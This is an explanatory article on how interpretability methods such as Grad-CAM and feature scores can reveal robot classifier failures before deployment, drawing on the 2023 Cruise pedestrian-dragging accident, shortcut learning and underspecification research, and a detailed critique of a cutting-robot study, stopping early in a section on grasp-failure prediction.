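# Using explanations of robot classifiers to anticipate failures before deployment

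## How can a robot's classifier pass its tests and still fail in use?

Many robots use classifiers, which are learned models that assign an input, such as a camera image or a force recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, measure how often it is right on other examples, and then let its output influence what the robot does. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, develops methods for finding out what a trained model's outputs depend on. Roboticists apply some of these methods to a classifier before the robot starts work, hoping to find errors that went unnoticed because it scored well on its tests.

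The classes depend on the job. A self-driving car's classifier sorts nearby objects into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. On a walking robot, the classes may be kinds of terrain, such as gravel or ice, and the robot slows down or changes its gait to suit. A robot arm may use the forces at its wrist to classify the state of contact, such as whether a peg is sliding or jammed, or whether a blade is stuck. A picking robot may use a classifier to predict whether an object will stay in the gripper. A policy is a learned model that outputs the robot's actions, such as a steering angle or a set of joint speeds, rather than a class.

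### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked and steered right but still struck her. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the software chose what the car did after a collision. The car would usually pull over out of traffic but sometimes stay where it was, depending partly on the location of the impact. The software classified this one as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman forward.

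The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released with a filing to California's utilities commission. The collision detection system classified impacts as front, rear, left side or right side, based on where the tracking software had placed the object just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidars (the laser sensors used for tracking) detected little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the system classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop required after a frontal impact. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached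 7.7 mph. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

The public copy of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and the readable parts do not show whether a trained model or hand-written rules made the four-way decision. So the accident is a documented case of a classification error that led to a harmful action, but it is not evidence about learned classifiers in particular.

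The software had performed well by a simple count of right and wrong outputs. It detected the pedestrian about 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, classified her correctly, and tracked her consistently until shortly after the Nissan struck her. The situation was also rare. The *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, five of them collisions. Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving records and run simulations for comparable circumstances, partly, it said, because they were rare. The defect would therefore hardly have changed average performance over ordinary driving. Yet Cruise estimated that all 950 recalled units had it, as one would expect of copies of the same software.

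### Errors inside a closed loop

In a test on recorded data, the classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. A working robot operates in a closed loop, where the classifier's output changes what the robot does and so changes its next input. In San Francisco, the wrong output set the car moving over the person it had hit. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, her feet and lower legs remained visible in a side camera the whole time, but the driving software neither classified nor tracked her after contact. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and a camera image shows her leg around the left rear wheel. That wheel turned out of step with the others. The car stopped for good 8.8 seconds after first touching her because it registered this as a malfunction, not because the software had detected a person.

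Two classifiers can both score 99% accuracy on a test and differ in safety because their errors are timed differently. Suppose a classifier runs ten times a second and is wrong on 1% of its inputs, or six times a minute, and the robot acts only after three identical outputs in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three consecutive errors is one in a million, and the robot will act on a mistake about once every 28 hours. If the six errors instead occur together, because glare obscures the camera's view for 0.6 seconds in every minute, the safeguard fails every minute. In 0.6 seconds, a car travelling at 18.6 mph, the speed at which the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, covers 5 metres.

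A failure mode is a set of errors that share a cause or a describable condition. In the Cruise recall, the condition was a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Once engineers can describe such a condition, they can stage it in simulation, collect data on it or keep the robot away from it. They couldn't do any of these with an error rate alone.

### What a held-out test measures

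The usual check before release is a held-out test. Engineers set aside part of the data they have collected, train the classifier on the rest, and measure its performance on the part they kept back. In symbols, let *P* be the distribution from which the collected inputs *X* and their correct labels *Y* come. Training looks for a function *f* with a low expected loss,

*R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

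where ℓ is a penalty for wrong outputs, and the held-out test estimates *f*'s performance on fresh draws from *P*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good result as a contract about average performance on future data from *P*. It promises nothing about other data. Any difference between the conditions of collection and the conditions of work is a deployment shift, and robots meet plenty of them: a replacement camera, another floor, a supplier who changes the packaging.

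The choice of score also matters. Accuracy, the share of correct outputs, is misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of grasps fail, a classifier that always outputs "holds" is 95% accurate but never detects a failure. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real failures) and recall (the share of real failures that set off an alarm). Another common score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a failure) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance level. Both scores measure performance only on the data that researchers collected, so a classifier can score well and still fail in conditions missing from that data.

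A classifier can pass its tests and still fail in use if it relies on a cue that matches the outcome in the test data but not where the robot works. In a made-up example, a team photographs 10,000 grasps, half of which held and half of which slipped. For convenience, it records most of the successes on a bench with a blue mat and most of the failures on a bench with a grey one, so mat colour matches the outcome in 98% of the pictures. The team trains a classifier, which learns to use only the mat. On a held-out set of 2,000 pictures, it gets 1,960 right, or 98%. The robot then moves to a warehouse where mat colour is unrelated to the outcome and matches it only half the time, so the classifier gets 1,000 of 2,000 grasps right, or 50%. The classifier has not changed, but its accuracy depends entirely on how often mat colour matches the outcome.

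The mat is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable connection to the task. In 40 of the held-out pictures, mat and outcome disagreed, and the classifier got all 40 wrong. But 40 errors in 2,000 pictures look like ordinary noise unless someone sorts the pictures by mat colour, which nobody would do without already suspecting the mat. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that validation and test sets often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so performance looks high during model selection and evaluation and can drop sharply in a new environment. In their experiments on image classifiers, validation data was also unreliable for choosing between models, because so few examples broke the correlation.

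### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

Researchers had been finding such cases for years before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, grouped them under the name shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Another classifier, meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, relied on markers that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common the disease was there. As D'Amour and colleagues summarise the 2020 paper, many models may do well on held-out data while only some of them match the intended solution. This happens partly because neural networks are biased towards simplicity. When several cues predict the label, the networks tend to rely on those that are easy to fit, and a coloured background is easier to fit than the geometry of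 a grip. Examples from robotics include a failure classifier that learned the position of a container.

Policies can fail in a similar way. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described what they called causal confusion in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the recordings include the dashboard, the policy can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because braking turns on the light, so when the policy is driving, the light comes on only if the policy is already braking. Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. A low error on the expert's recordings gives little warning of this mistake, because the mistake shows up when the policy's own actions determine what it sees next.

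### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the example of the mats, a classifier that examined the grip and was right 95% of the time everywhere would score lower on the held-out test than the one that uses the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that a better model has to score worse on the available data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

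But suppose the rival also scores 98%. The test then doesn't distinguish the two models, and which one the team ends up with may depend on a random number. This is called underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data but may behave differently once conditions change.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other arbitrary choices. The team then ran stress tests on all 50 models, using images designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Some were ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions. Others came from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

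| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models' scores were spread 24 times as widely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's ordinary score was at best weakly related to its score under corruption. Pixelation hurt all 50 models badly. Scores fell by some 56 points on average, and the choice of seed changed that by only a few points either way. Still, a buyer comparing test scores could not have predicted how badly a particular model would suffer. On ObjectNet, the more natural kind of shift, average accuracy varied much less, but the models still differed in which pictures they got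 wrong. Two models gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images on average, against 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

In an experiment closer to a robot engineer's situation, the same researchers trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random initialisation of the last training stage. They then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the ten classifiers on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new photographs (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. None of this work involved robots, but robot classifiers can also have test scores too close to distinguish them, as in one set built for a cutting robot.

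D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test explicitly for the behaviour they need wherever the held-out test does not guarantee it. This is sound advice, but somebody has to think of the right stress test. ImageNet researchers thought to test pixelation, whereas a team with two mats on its benches may never think to test whether the mats affect the classifier.

### Explanations and what one might do with them

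An explanation is a human-readable account of which inputs, concepts, training examples or internal features a model's output depended on. If it is correct, it could suggest a test that the developers had not thought of.

There are several kinds of explanation. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. On a picture of a grasp, it might highlight the mat. Feature scores do the same for named quantities, such as object width or grip force. Concept methods measure how sensitive the output is to a property that people have defined, such as "transparent" or "striped".

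Other methods return examples instead of scores. Some search the training data for the examples that most influenced an output, which may reveal a batch of wrong labels. Others choose or generate inputs that provoke a particular behaviour, such as a confident mistake, or produce counterfactuals, which are minimally altered inputs that flip the classifier's decision. Researchers also study internal features, the patterns of activity inside the network. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features, which researchers can study one at a time.

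Explaining one decision is a different task from describing how a classifier behaves overall. A heatmap for a single grasp may explain that grasp accurately and still not show how the classifier will decide others. Some methods try to describe the overall behaviour directly, for example by synthesising the input that most strongly activates a class. Spectral Relevance Analysis, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender examine, instead clusters the attribution maps of many individual inputs, so a group of pictures that the classifier decides by their background may show up as a cluster. However, Zhou (2023) notes in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* that the predominant practice is to try to understand a model from one or a few explanations. In his study of two text classifiers, people who did this risked over-generalising. He also argues for choosing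 more carefully which inputs to explain, starting from a behaviour of interest, such as high-confidence errors, rather than from arbitrary examples.

An explanation can also be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. A heatmap that highlights the gripper will look sensible to an engineer, but it is unfaithful if the classifier used the mat. The natural way to check faithfulness is to intervene, which means deliberately changing an input, an internal feature or the scene to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In the warehouse example, an engineer would swap the mats and leave everything else alone.

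*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on self-driving cars and identifies five uses for explainable methods: building models that are interpretable by design, approximating opaque models with simpler ones, monitoring, giving users supplementary explanations, and validation. Monitoring includes runtime monitors, programs that watch a robot during operation and warn of likely failure. Validation is closest to a more ambitious proposal, which is to infer from the explanations where the classifier will fail and act before deployment. With the mats, an engineer would notice the highlighted background, predict errors for secure grasps on grey mats, test the prediction by photographing a hundred such grasps, and then collect new data with the mat colours mixed.

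The explanation may be unfaithful to the classifier, or the engineer may infer the wrong failure condition from it. The condition may never occur in the robot's work. A plain stress test might also have found the same fault with less effort. This last objection is strongest when engineers already suspect a specific weakness, since Zhou points out that a suspected weakness is relatively easy to test for. The harder case, according to Zhou, is when developers know that something may be wrong but not what. If explanations are worth the effort, it is probably in this case.

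The Cruise accident shows roughly what this inference would involve. An explanation of the collision detector's outputs on ordinary impacts might have shown that they depended on the tracked position of the object just before contact. Someone would then have had to ask when that position could be wrong, think of an object that the lidars could barely detect, and realize that a person lying in the road could be such an object. These steps seem short in hindsight, but we can only guess whether anyone would have taken them before October 2023.

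## What did visual explanations of force and motion data reveal about a cutting robot?

A robot arm that cuts vegetables can get its knife stuck, and if it keeps pushing, the forces may grow until the robot shuts down. A classifier that predicts the shutdown a fraction of a second ahead gives the robot time to change its motion. False alarms interrupt cuts that were going well, and alarms that come too late don't prevent the shutdown. *Interpretability in Contact-Rich Manipulation via Kinodynamic Images* (Mitsioni, Mänttäri and colleagues, 2021) trained several such classifiers and used heatmaps to see which measurements each one relied on. The researchers describe it as the first work on the interpretability of neural networks in contact-rich manipulation, meaning tasks that a robot does by pressing on things, such as pushing and cutting.

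Mitsioni and colleagues' classifiers used forces and movements instead of camera images. Force readings can contain information that images lack. For example, in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a classifier diagnosed grasp failures from force data, while diagnosis from a camera frame taken before the attempt was no better than chance, because grip force, weight and friction can't be seen before contact. But columns of force readings are hard for people to interpret, and heatmap methods had mostly been used on classifiers of single images, so the team turned the readings into pictures.

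### Building a kinodynamic image

A kinodynamic image is a grid of coloured pixels that records 0.05 seconds of the robot's work. The controller runs at 200 Hz, and the researchers divide the stream of measurements into non-overlapping blocks of ten. Each block becomes an image ten pixels wide and nine pixels high, with one row per feature. Three rows hold the tool's displacement along the X, Y and Z axes, three hold the force along those axes, and three hold the control input, the velocity the controller commands. A colour scale turns each value into the red, green and blue of one pixel. In the cutting task, the knife saws back and forth along Y and slices downwards along Z, while X, the sideways direction, should matter little.

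With some practice, a person can recognise the state of a cut from such an image. While the knife is approaching the vegetable, the downward displacement row has colour but the force rows do not. In a successful cut, both displacement and force appear on the sawing and slicing axes. When the knife is trapped, the forces on those two axes are high.

Mitsioni and colleagues scale the data in two ways. For training, they scale each row separately so that the network treats features measured in different units equally. For viewing, they scale the three displacement rows, the three force rows and the three control rows as groups, each by its largest absolute value. Suppose the force along the direction of work reaches 10 newtons and the sideways force, which is only sensor noise, never exceeds 0.2 newtons. The noise then fills the whole colour range in the training image, but in the viewing image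 it departs from the neutral colour by at most 2% as much as the working force does. The viewing image is much easier to understand, but the network never receives it. A heatmap can therefore highlight a row that looks blank to the engineer but had strong contrast in the training image.

The researchers also noticed that the colour they used for neutral values could bias the network's training and change the results. On a scale that runs from blue through white to red, for example, a force of zero becomes a white pixel, which has the highest possible value in all three colour channels. They recommend a one-directional scale for tasks such as pushing, where all quantities have the same sign, and a two-directional scale for tasks where positive and negative values have different effects.

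Grad-CAM, the heatmap method they chose, does not need a coloured image as input. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) applies it and several related methods directly to time series, with the normalised values as the network's input. A team could train the network on these values and draw the coloured image only for people to inspect, which would remove the colour scale as a source of error.

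Most of the networks in the study are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. An ordinary image filter spans several pixels in each direction, so in a kinodynamic image it would mix neighbouring rows, even though their order is arbitrary. The researchers therefore made every filter one row high, so it slides along time only. The three layers have filters 5, 3 and 1 timesteps long and produce 32, 64 and 128 maps. Without padding at the edges, the ten timesteps shrink to six and then to four, so the last layer outputs 128 maps of nine rows by four positions. Each position depends on seven consecutive timesteps and shares six of them with its neighbour. A heatmap built from these maps can distinguish features, but it gives little information about timing within a block.

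A single fully connected layer then computes two class scores, one for "moving" and one for "stuck", each a weighted sum of the 4,608 values in the maps (128 × 9 × 4). Another network is recurrent, with a form of memory, and takes the three most recent images together.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised the method for convolutional networks that classify photographs. Let *y*<sup>c</sup> be the network's score for class *c* before its conversion into a probability, and let *A*<sup>k</sup> be the *k*-th map in the last convolutional layer. The gradient ∂*y*<sup>c</sup>/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which the score rises when the value at position (*i*, *j*) of that map rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all *Z* positions to get one weight per map:

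α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂*y*<sup>c</sup>/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

It then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

*L*<sup>c</sup> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> *A*<sup>k</sup>)

A toy network might have two maps of three positions each, where the positions stand for downward displacement, sawing force and downward control input. The maps are [0, 2, 4] and [3, 1, 0], and their weights for the class "stuck" are 0.5 and −1. The weighted maps are [0, 1, 2] and [−3, −1, 0], which sum to [−3, 0, 2]. Setting the negative value to zero gives the heatmap [0, 0, 2], and an engineer would conclude that the control input led the network to predict a stuck blade.

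Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they want the parts of the input that raise the score for the chosen class, and negative parts probably belong to other classes. With only two classes, this hides useful evidence against the chosen class. The −3 in the example suggests that the displacement counted strongly against "stuck", but an engineer who looks only at the heatmap for "stuck" will not see it.

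The heatmap has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, which is 14 × 14 cells in a common photograph classifier. Mitsioni and colleagues saw this coarseness as an advantage because they cared about whole rows. They also cited randomisation tests in which Grad-CAM, unlike many other methods, was sensitive to the network's parameters. Their method applies only to classifiers, not policies, and they left continuous outputs to future work. Grad-CAM's formula does not impose this limit, since Selvaraju and colleagues define it for any differentiable output.

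### Pushing a box

The researchers began with pushing because people understand its physics well enough to judge whether a heatmap makes sense. The robot pushed a 190-gram box along a track, in three pushes lasting 20 seconds in total. The researchers varied the friction by using extra weights of 275, 370 and 645 grams and five surfaces, from sandpaper to smooth crafting paper, and kept 48 recordings. The classifier predicted whether the box would still be moving five blocks (0.25 seconds) later. The label was "stopped" if the displacement at that moment was no more than 0.08 mm. On test data, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.97 for "moving" and 0.95 for "stopped".

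Mitsioni and colleagues then examined the heatmaps for one recording in which the box stopped. At first the network's output depended on the force in the direction of pushing, and later on the lack of displacement in that direction. The output switched to "stopped" four blocks, or 0.2 seconds, after the correct label had changed. Since the label refers to a moment 0.25 seconds ahead, this left only about 0.05 seconds of warning. By then the sideways displacement and force also influenced the output, although the track prevented the box from moving sideways.

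The researchers conclude that inspections like this can identify networks that depend on irrelevant features and may not be robust to disturbance or noise. This suspicion is reasonable, and the network may have come to rely on sideways readings because the training images stretch sideways noise to the same range as the real signal. But the team could not use its recordings to test whether this reliance makes the network less robust, because it had discarded every one in which the box rotated by accident or met significant friction on the other axes. Relying on sideways readings would do the most harm in those cases.

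### Cutting networks with nearly equal scores

Cutting is harder to model because the two directions of movement interact. The knife usually has to overcome friction by sawing before it can slice downwards. Mitsioni and colleagues recorded 43 cuts of zucchini, potatoes and carrots. They varied how compliant the controller was to outside forces, how long each motion took (2 to 4 seconds), how far the knife sawed (3 to 5 cm) and how far it moved down with each repetition (1 or 2 cm). They labelled a block "stuck" if the downward displacement three blocks later was at most 0.05 mm. They defined displacement as the change between blocks, so this threshold corresponds to a speed of about 1 mm per second.

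The researchers trained four networks for cutting. C1 and C2 (EventNetC1 and EventNetC2) have the same structure and training data. They differ only in their random seed and their learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. CLSTM is the recurrent network. Gen predicts two blocks ahead instead of three, and its training data included no zucchini.

| Network | Learning rate | Looks ahead | F1 "moving", training / test | F1 "stuck", training / test |
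|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.0003 | 0.25 s | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| C1 | 0.001 | 0.15 s | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| C2 | 0.0005 | 0.15 s | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| CLSTM | 0.001 | 0.15 s | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Gen (tested on zucchini) | 0.001 | 0.10 s | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.55 |

The test set was a quarter of the data. The paper does not specify whether blocks from one recording could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the test scores may be somewhat too high, because neighbouring blocks of one cut resemble each other.

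These scores give an engineer no reason to prefer C1 to C2, so the pair is an example of underspecification in robotics. To look for differences, the researchers followed three networks through one recording in which the blade stopped. Well before the stop, all three relied to some degree on downward displacement. One block before the correct label changed to "stuck", only C2 had shifted to the sawing direction, where its heatmap highlighted the lack of displacement and the accompanying force. When the label changed, all three still gave the wrong output. One block later, C2 relied on the lack of displacement and correctly predicted a stuck blade, while downward displacement had dropped out of C1's heatmap and C1 was still wrong. CLSTM was correct only three blocks after the change, when the forces began to affect its output. Under the labelling rule, its alarm would have come at about the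 moment the blade stopped.

This is one transition from 43 recordings, and C1 and C2 each misclassify roughly 15% of blocks. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about a quarter of all blocks, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of which network is generally faster. Comparing the networks' outputs around every recorded stop would have measured the delay directly, without heatmaps. The heatmaps could then have helped to explain any consistent difference.

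### Which feature drove each decision

To describe the networks' overall behaviour, Mitsioni and colleagues went through the whole test set of 2,826 blocks and counted how often each feature was the main reason for an output. They kept separate counts for correct and incorrect outputs of each class. (An alternative they mention is to count every feature whose heatmap value exceeds a threshold.)

C1 relied most on downward displacement in correct predictions of both "moving" and "stuck", and made little use of the sawing direction. The researchers call this a one-sided view of the task. C2 also used downward displacement to recognise a moving blade, but recognised a stuck one mostly by the downward control input, with some influence from the sawing and slicing forces and the sawing displacement. The researchers considered this a better reflection of how cutting works. CLSTM recognised a moving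 blade mainly by displacement and control input in the sawing direction, and a stuck one almost entirely by the downward control input.

Counting over the whole test set is better evidence than a single transition, but it depends on Grad-CAM scoring each row correctly, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it does so in these networks. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can highlight locations that a network did not use. This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole map. When a network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradient at each position is the weight that this layer gives to the position, so averaging discards the information about which positions have large weights and which have little or none.

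In the toy example, the first map had a weight of 0.5. Suppose this was the average of 1.5 for displacement, 0 for sawing force and 0 for control input. The map's values were [0, 2, 4], so its true contributions to the score are 0 × 1.5, 2 × 0 and 4 × 0, which are all zero. If the second map's weight is −1 at every position, its contributions are −3, −1 and 0. Grad-CAM highlighted only the control input, even though it contributed nothing to the score for "stuck".

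This matters more for kinodynamic images than for photographs. The filters are one row high and the network applies the same ones to every row, so displacement and force are processed identically until the final layer. Only the weights in that layer can distinguish one feature from another, and Grad-CAM averages them across all nine rows. Two rows with identical traces must therefore get identical scores in the heatmap, even if one of them has no effect on the network's output. In the convolutional networks as the paper describes them, a row stands out because of the pattern of its values, regardless of how much that feature affects the output.

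The published counts may still be roughly right, because the rows that vary most during a cut may also be the ones to which the network gives the most weight. They could easily be checked with HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, which multiplies every value by its own gradient before adding up the maps. They proved that for a network with a single fully connected layer at the end, the result shows exactly what each position added to the class score. Switching methods can change the conclusion. In one of their chest-scan examples, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had detected a lung abnormality from the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

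### Cutting an unfamiliar vegetable

In their last experiment, Mitsioni and colleagues trained Gen on potatoes and carrots and tested it on zucchini. Its F1 score was 0.91 for "moving" and only 0.55 for "stuck". They then used the heatmaps to look for the cause.

The paper calls errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but the meaning of "positive" appears to change between the main text and the zucchini chart. In the main text, a positive is a moving blade. The chart lists 73 true positives, 725 true negatives, 32 false negatives and 86 false positives. If a positive were a moving blade here too, the F1 score for "moving" would be 2 × 73 / (2 × 73 + 32 + 86), or 0.55, and the score for "stuck" would be 0.92. The published scores are the other way round, apart from a difference of 0.01, so a positive in the chart must be a stuck blade. The terms "false stuck alarm" and "missed stop"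 avoid this confusion.

| | Network's output: "moving" | Network's output: "stuck" |
|---|---|---|
| Blade moving (811 blocks) | 725 | 86 false stuck alarms |
| Blade stuck (105 blocks) | 32 missed stops | 73 |

In the false stuck alarms, the downward control input dominated the heatmaps. The researchers explain that they had commanded more aggressive motions when collecting the zucchini data, because zucchini is much easier to cut than potatoes or carrots and was unlikely to cause a shutdown. Those motions led to higher control inputs. With a potato or a carrot, a control input that high would probably have meant that the knife was meeting too much resistance to move. They attribute the missed stops mainly to differences in the motion profiles.

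The controller's equations show how one number can have two meanings. In the paper's notation, the commanded velocity works out as

**u** = **K**<sub>a</sub>**f**<sub>s</sub> − **K**<sub>p</sub>**e** + **v**<sub>d</sub>,

where **f**<sub>s</sub> is the measured force, **e** is the tool's distance from its planned position, **v**<sub>d</sub> is the planned velocity, and **K**<sub>a</sub> and **K**<sub>p</sub> are fixed gains. If the blade sticks, it falls behind its planned position, and the middle term raises the command. A faster plan raises the last term, and with it the command, even when the blade is cutting freely. A network that relies on the size of the command has found a shortcut, which works as long as the plans are similar and fails when someone plans a faster cut.

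This is the most useful result in the paper because it links a poor score to a condition that engineers can act on. They could record aggressive cuts of harder vegetables or give the network the planned velocity as an extra row. But the heatmaps did not anticipate the failure, since the researchers already had the low score and knew how they had cut the zucchini when they looked for an explanation.

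The F1 scores also make Gen's performance on zucchini look worse than it was. Stuck blocks made up 11% of the zucchini data, against about half of the main cutting test set, and F1 for a class falls as the class gets rarer, even if the network is no worse at recognising it. The counts published for the main test set fit C1's scores best. If they are C1's, it raised a false stuck alarm in 16% of moving blocks and missed 15% of stuck ones. With the zucchini set's mix of blocks, a network with those error rates would have F1 scores of 0.91 for moving and 0.56 for stuck, almost the same as Gen's 0.91 and 0.55. Gen misclassified 13% of the zucchini blocks, while its training scores imply an error rate of about 16% on the potatoes and carrots it was trained on.

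Gen raised false stuck alarms in 11% of moving zucchini blocks, a lower rate than C1's on familiar vegetables, but it missed 30% of stuck blocks, about twice C1's rate. The comparison is rough because C1 predicts further ahead and there were only 105 stuck blocks. Still, the unfamiliar vegetable seems to have caused more missed stuck blocks rather than more false alarms, while the control-input explanation concerns the false alarms. That explanation could be correct for each of the 86 false alarms even if aggressive commands did not make false alarms more common overall. Comparing the false alarm rates for gentle and aggressive zucchini cuts would show whether they did, but the paper does not report those rates separately.

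### The claim about deployment

Mitsioni and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help distinguish models whose scores look the same but that "will behave differently during deployment". In her doctoral thesis, *Safety Aspects of Data-Driven Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Mitsioni (2022) states that interpreting a model's decisions helps anticipate failures before the model goes onto the robot. Both claims go further than the experiments, because the team inspected recorded data and did not run C1, C2 and CLSTM on the robot to see whether the predicted differences appeared. In the paper's discussion, they suggest more cautiously that differences in the models' reasoning could lead to delayed responses or to sensitivity to unimportant features.

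Two networks can rely on different features and still give the same outputs. When a blade sticks in a potato, the downward displacement drops while the forces and the control input rise, so a network can detect the stop from any of them. The choice of feature affects the outputs only when these signals stop changing together, as happened when the team cut zucchini with aggressive commands. Even then, different outputs may not change what the robot does, because that depends on the module that responds to the alarm, for example by changing the controller's settings. The paper does not test such a module.

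The study's results lead to conflicting predictions about C1 and C2. The researchers preferred C2's use of features, and C2 detected the stop faster in the recording they examined. But C2 recognised a stuck blade mainly by the downward control input, the feature they blame for Gen's false alarms on zucchini. If they are right, C2 should be more likely than C1 to raise false alarms when someone commands an aggressive cut. C2 may have avoided this problem because its training data, unlike Gen's, was not limited to potatoes and carrots. The existing recordings could have been used to check this, at least outside the closed loop, but the paper reports no such comparison.

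It is also unclear what caused the difference between C1 and C2. The researchers changed the learning rate and the random seed together and report one training run for each network. Without several runs at each learning rate, we can't tell whether C2's use of features is typical of its settings or due to its particular seed. The researchers propose using the method to monitor whether changes in training consistently produce networks with similar performance and use of features. This would need many more runs than the paper contains, but networks this small should take little compute to train.

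It seems the classifiers could have been tested on the robot. In *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for the Contact-Rich Task of Food Cutting*, Mitsioni had already used a learned model of the cutting forces and movements to help control the knife, and had measured cutting rates on familiar and unfamiliar objects. C1 and C2 could have taken turns triggering the same corrective action over a series of gentle and aggressive cuts while the team counted unnecessary interruptions and shutdowns. Some later work still lacks similar trials. For example, *Simultaneous Estimation of Manipulation Skill and Hand Grasp Force* (2025), which applies Grad-CAM to a model that recognises manipulation skills from ultrasound images of the forearm, leaves testing its insights in real robotic tasks to future work.

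## What do feature scores reveal about classifiers that predict grasp failure?

Mitsioni and colleagues turned force readings into pictures so that they could use a heatmap method. When a classifier takes a short list of named measurements, researchers can compute feature scores directly. An engineer can then see the measurements ranked by importance, with the torque in one joint at the top, for example, and the speed of another near the bottom.

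A group at the University of Louisville has applied such scores to grasp failure in a series of papers since 2020, using data from a simulated hand made by the Shadow Robot Company. The hand has three fingers, each with three joints, and the simulator records every joint's position, velocity and effort (torque). The hand grips a ball and shakes it. A robustness value reflects how much the distance between palm and ball varies during the shake, and a grasp counts as failed if this value is below 100. The classifier predicts the outcome from the joint readings. Effort readings provide little information about a grip until the fingers touch something, so the classifier probably assesses existing grips rather than planned ones. A warning could still give the robot time to grasp again or change its strategy, as Alvanpour, Das and colleagues (2020) intended in *Robot Failure Mode Prediction with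 Explainable Machine Learning*.

### Models that people can read

Some classifiers are readable by design. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single measurements, such as whether the effort in one joint exceeds a threshold, and each path ends in a prediction. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees and neural networks are harder to read, because boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and a neural network passes the measurements through several layers of weighted sums.

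Alvanpour and colleagues compared readable models with opaque ones and concluded that engineers don't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get explanations, because an explanation method can be applied to an accurate opaque model after training. They used Tree SHAP, which works on tree-based models such as LightGBM's boosted trees.

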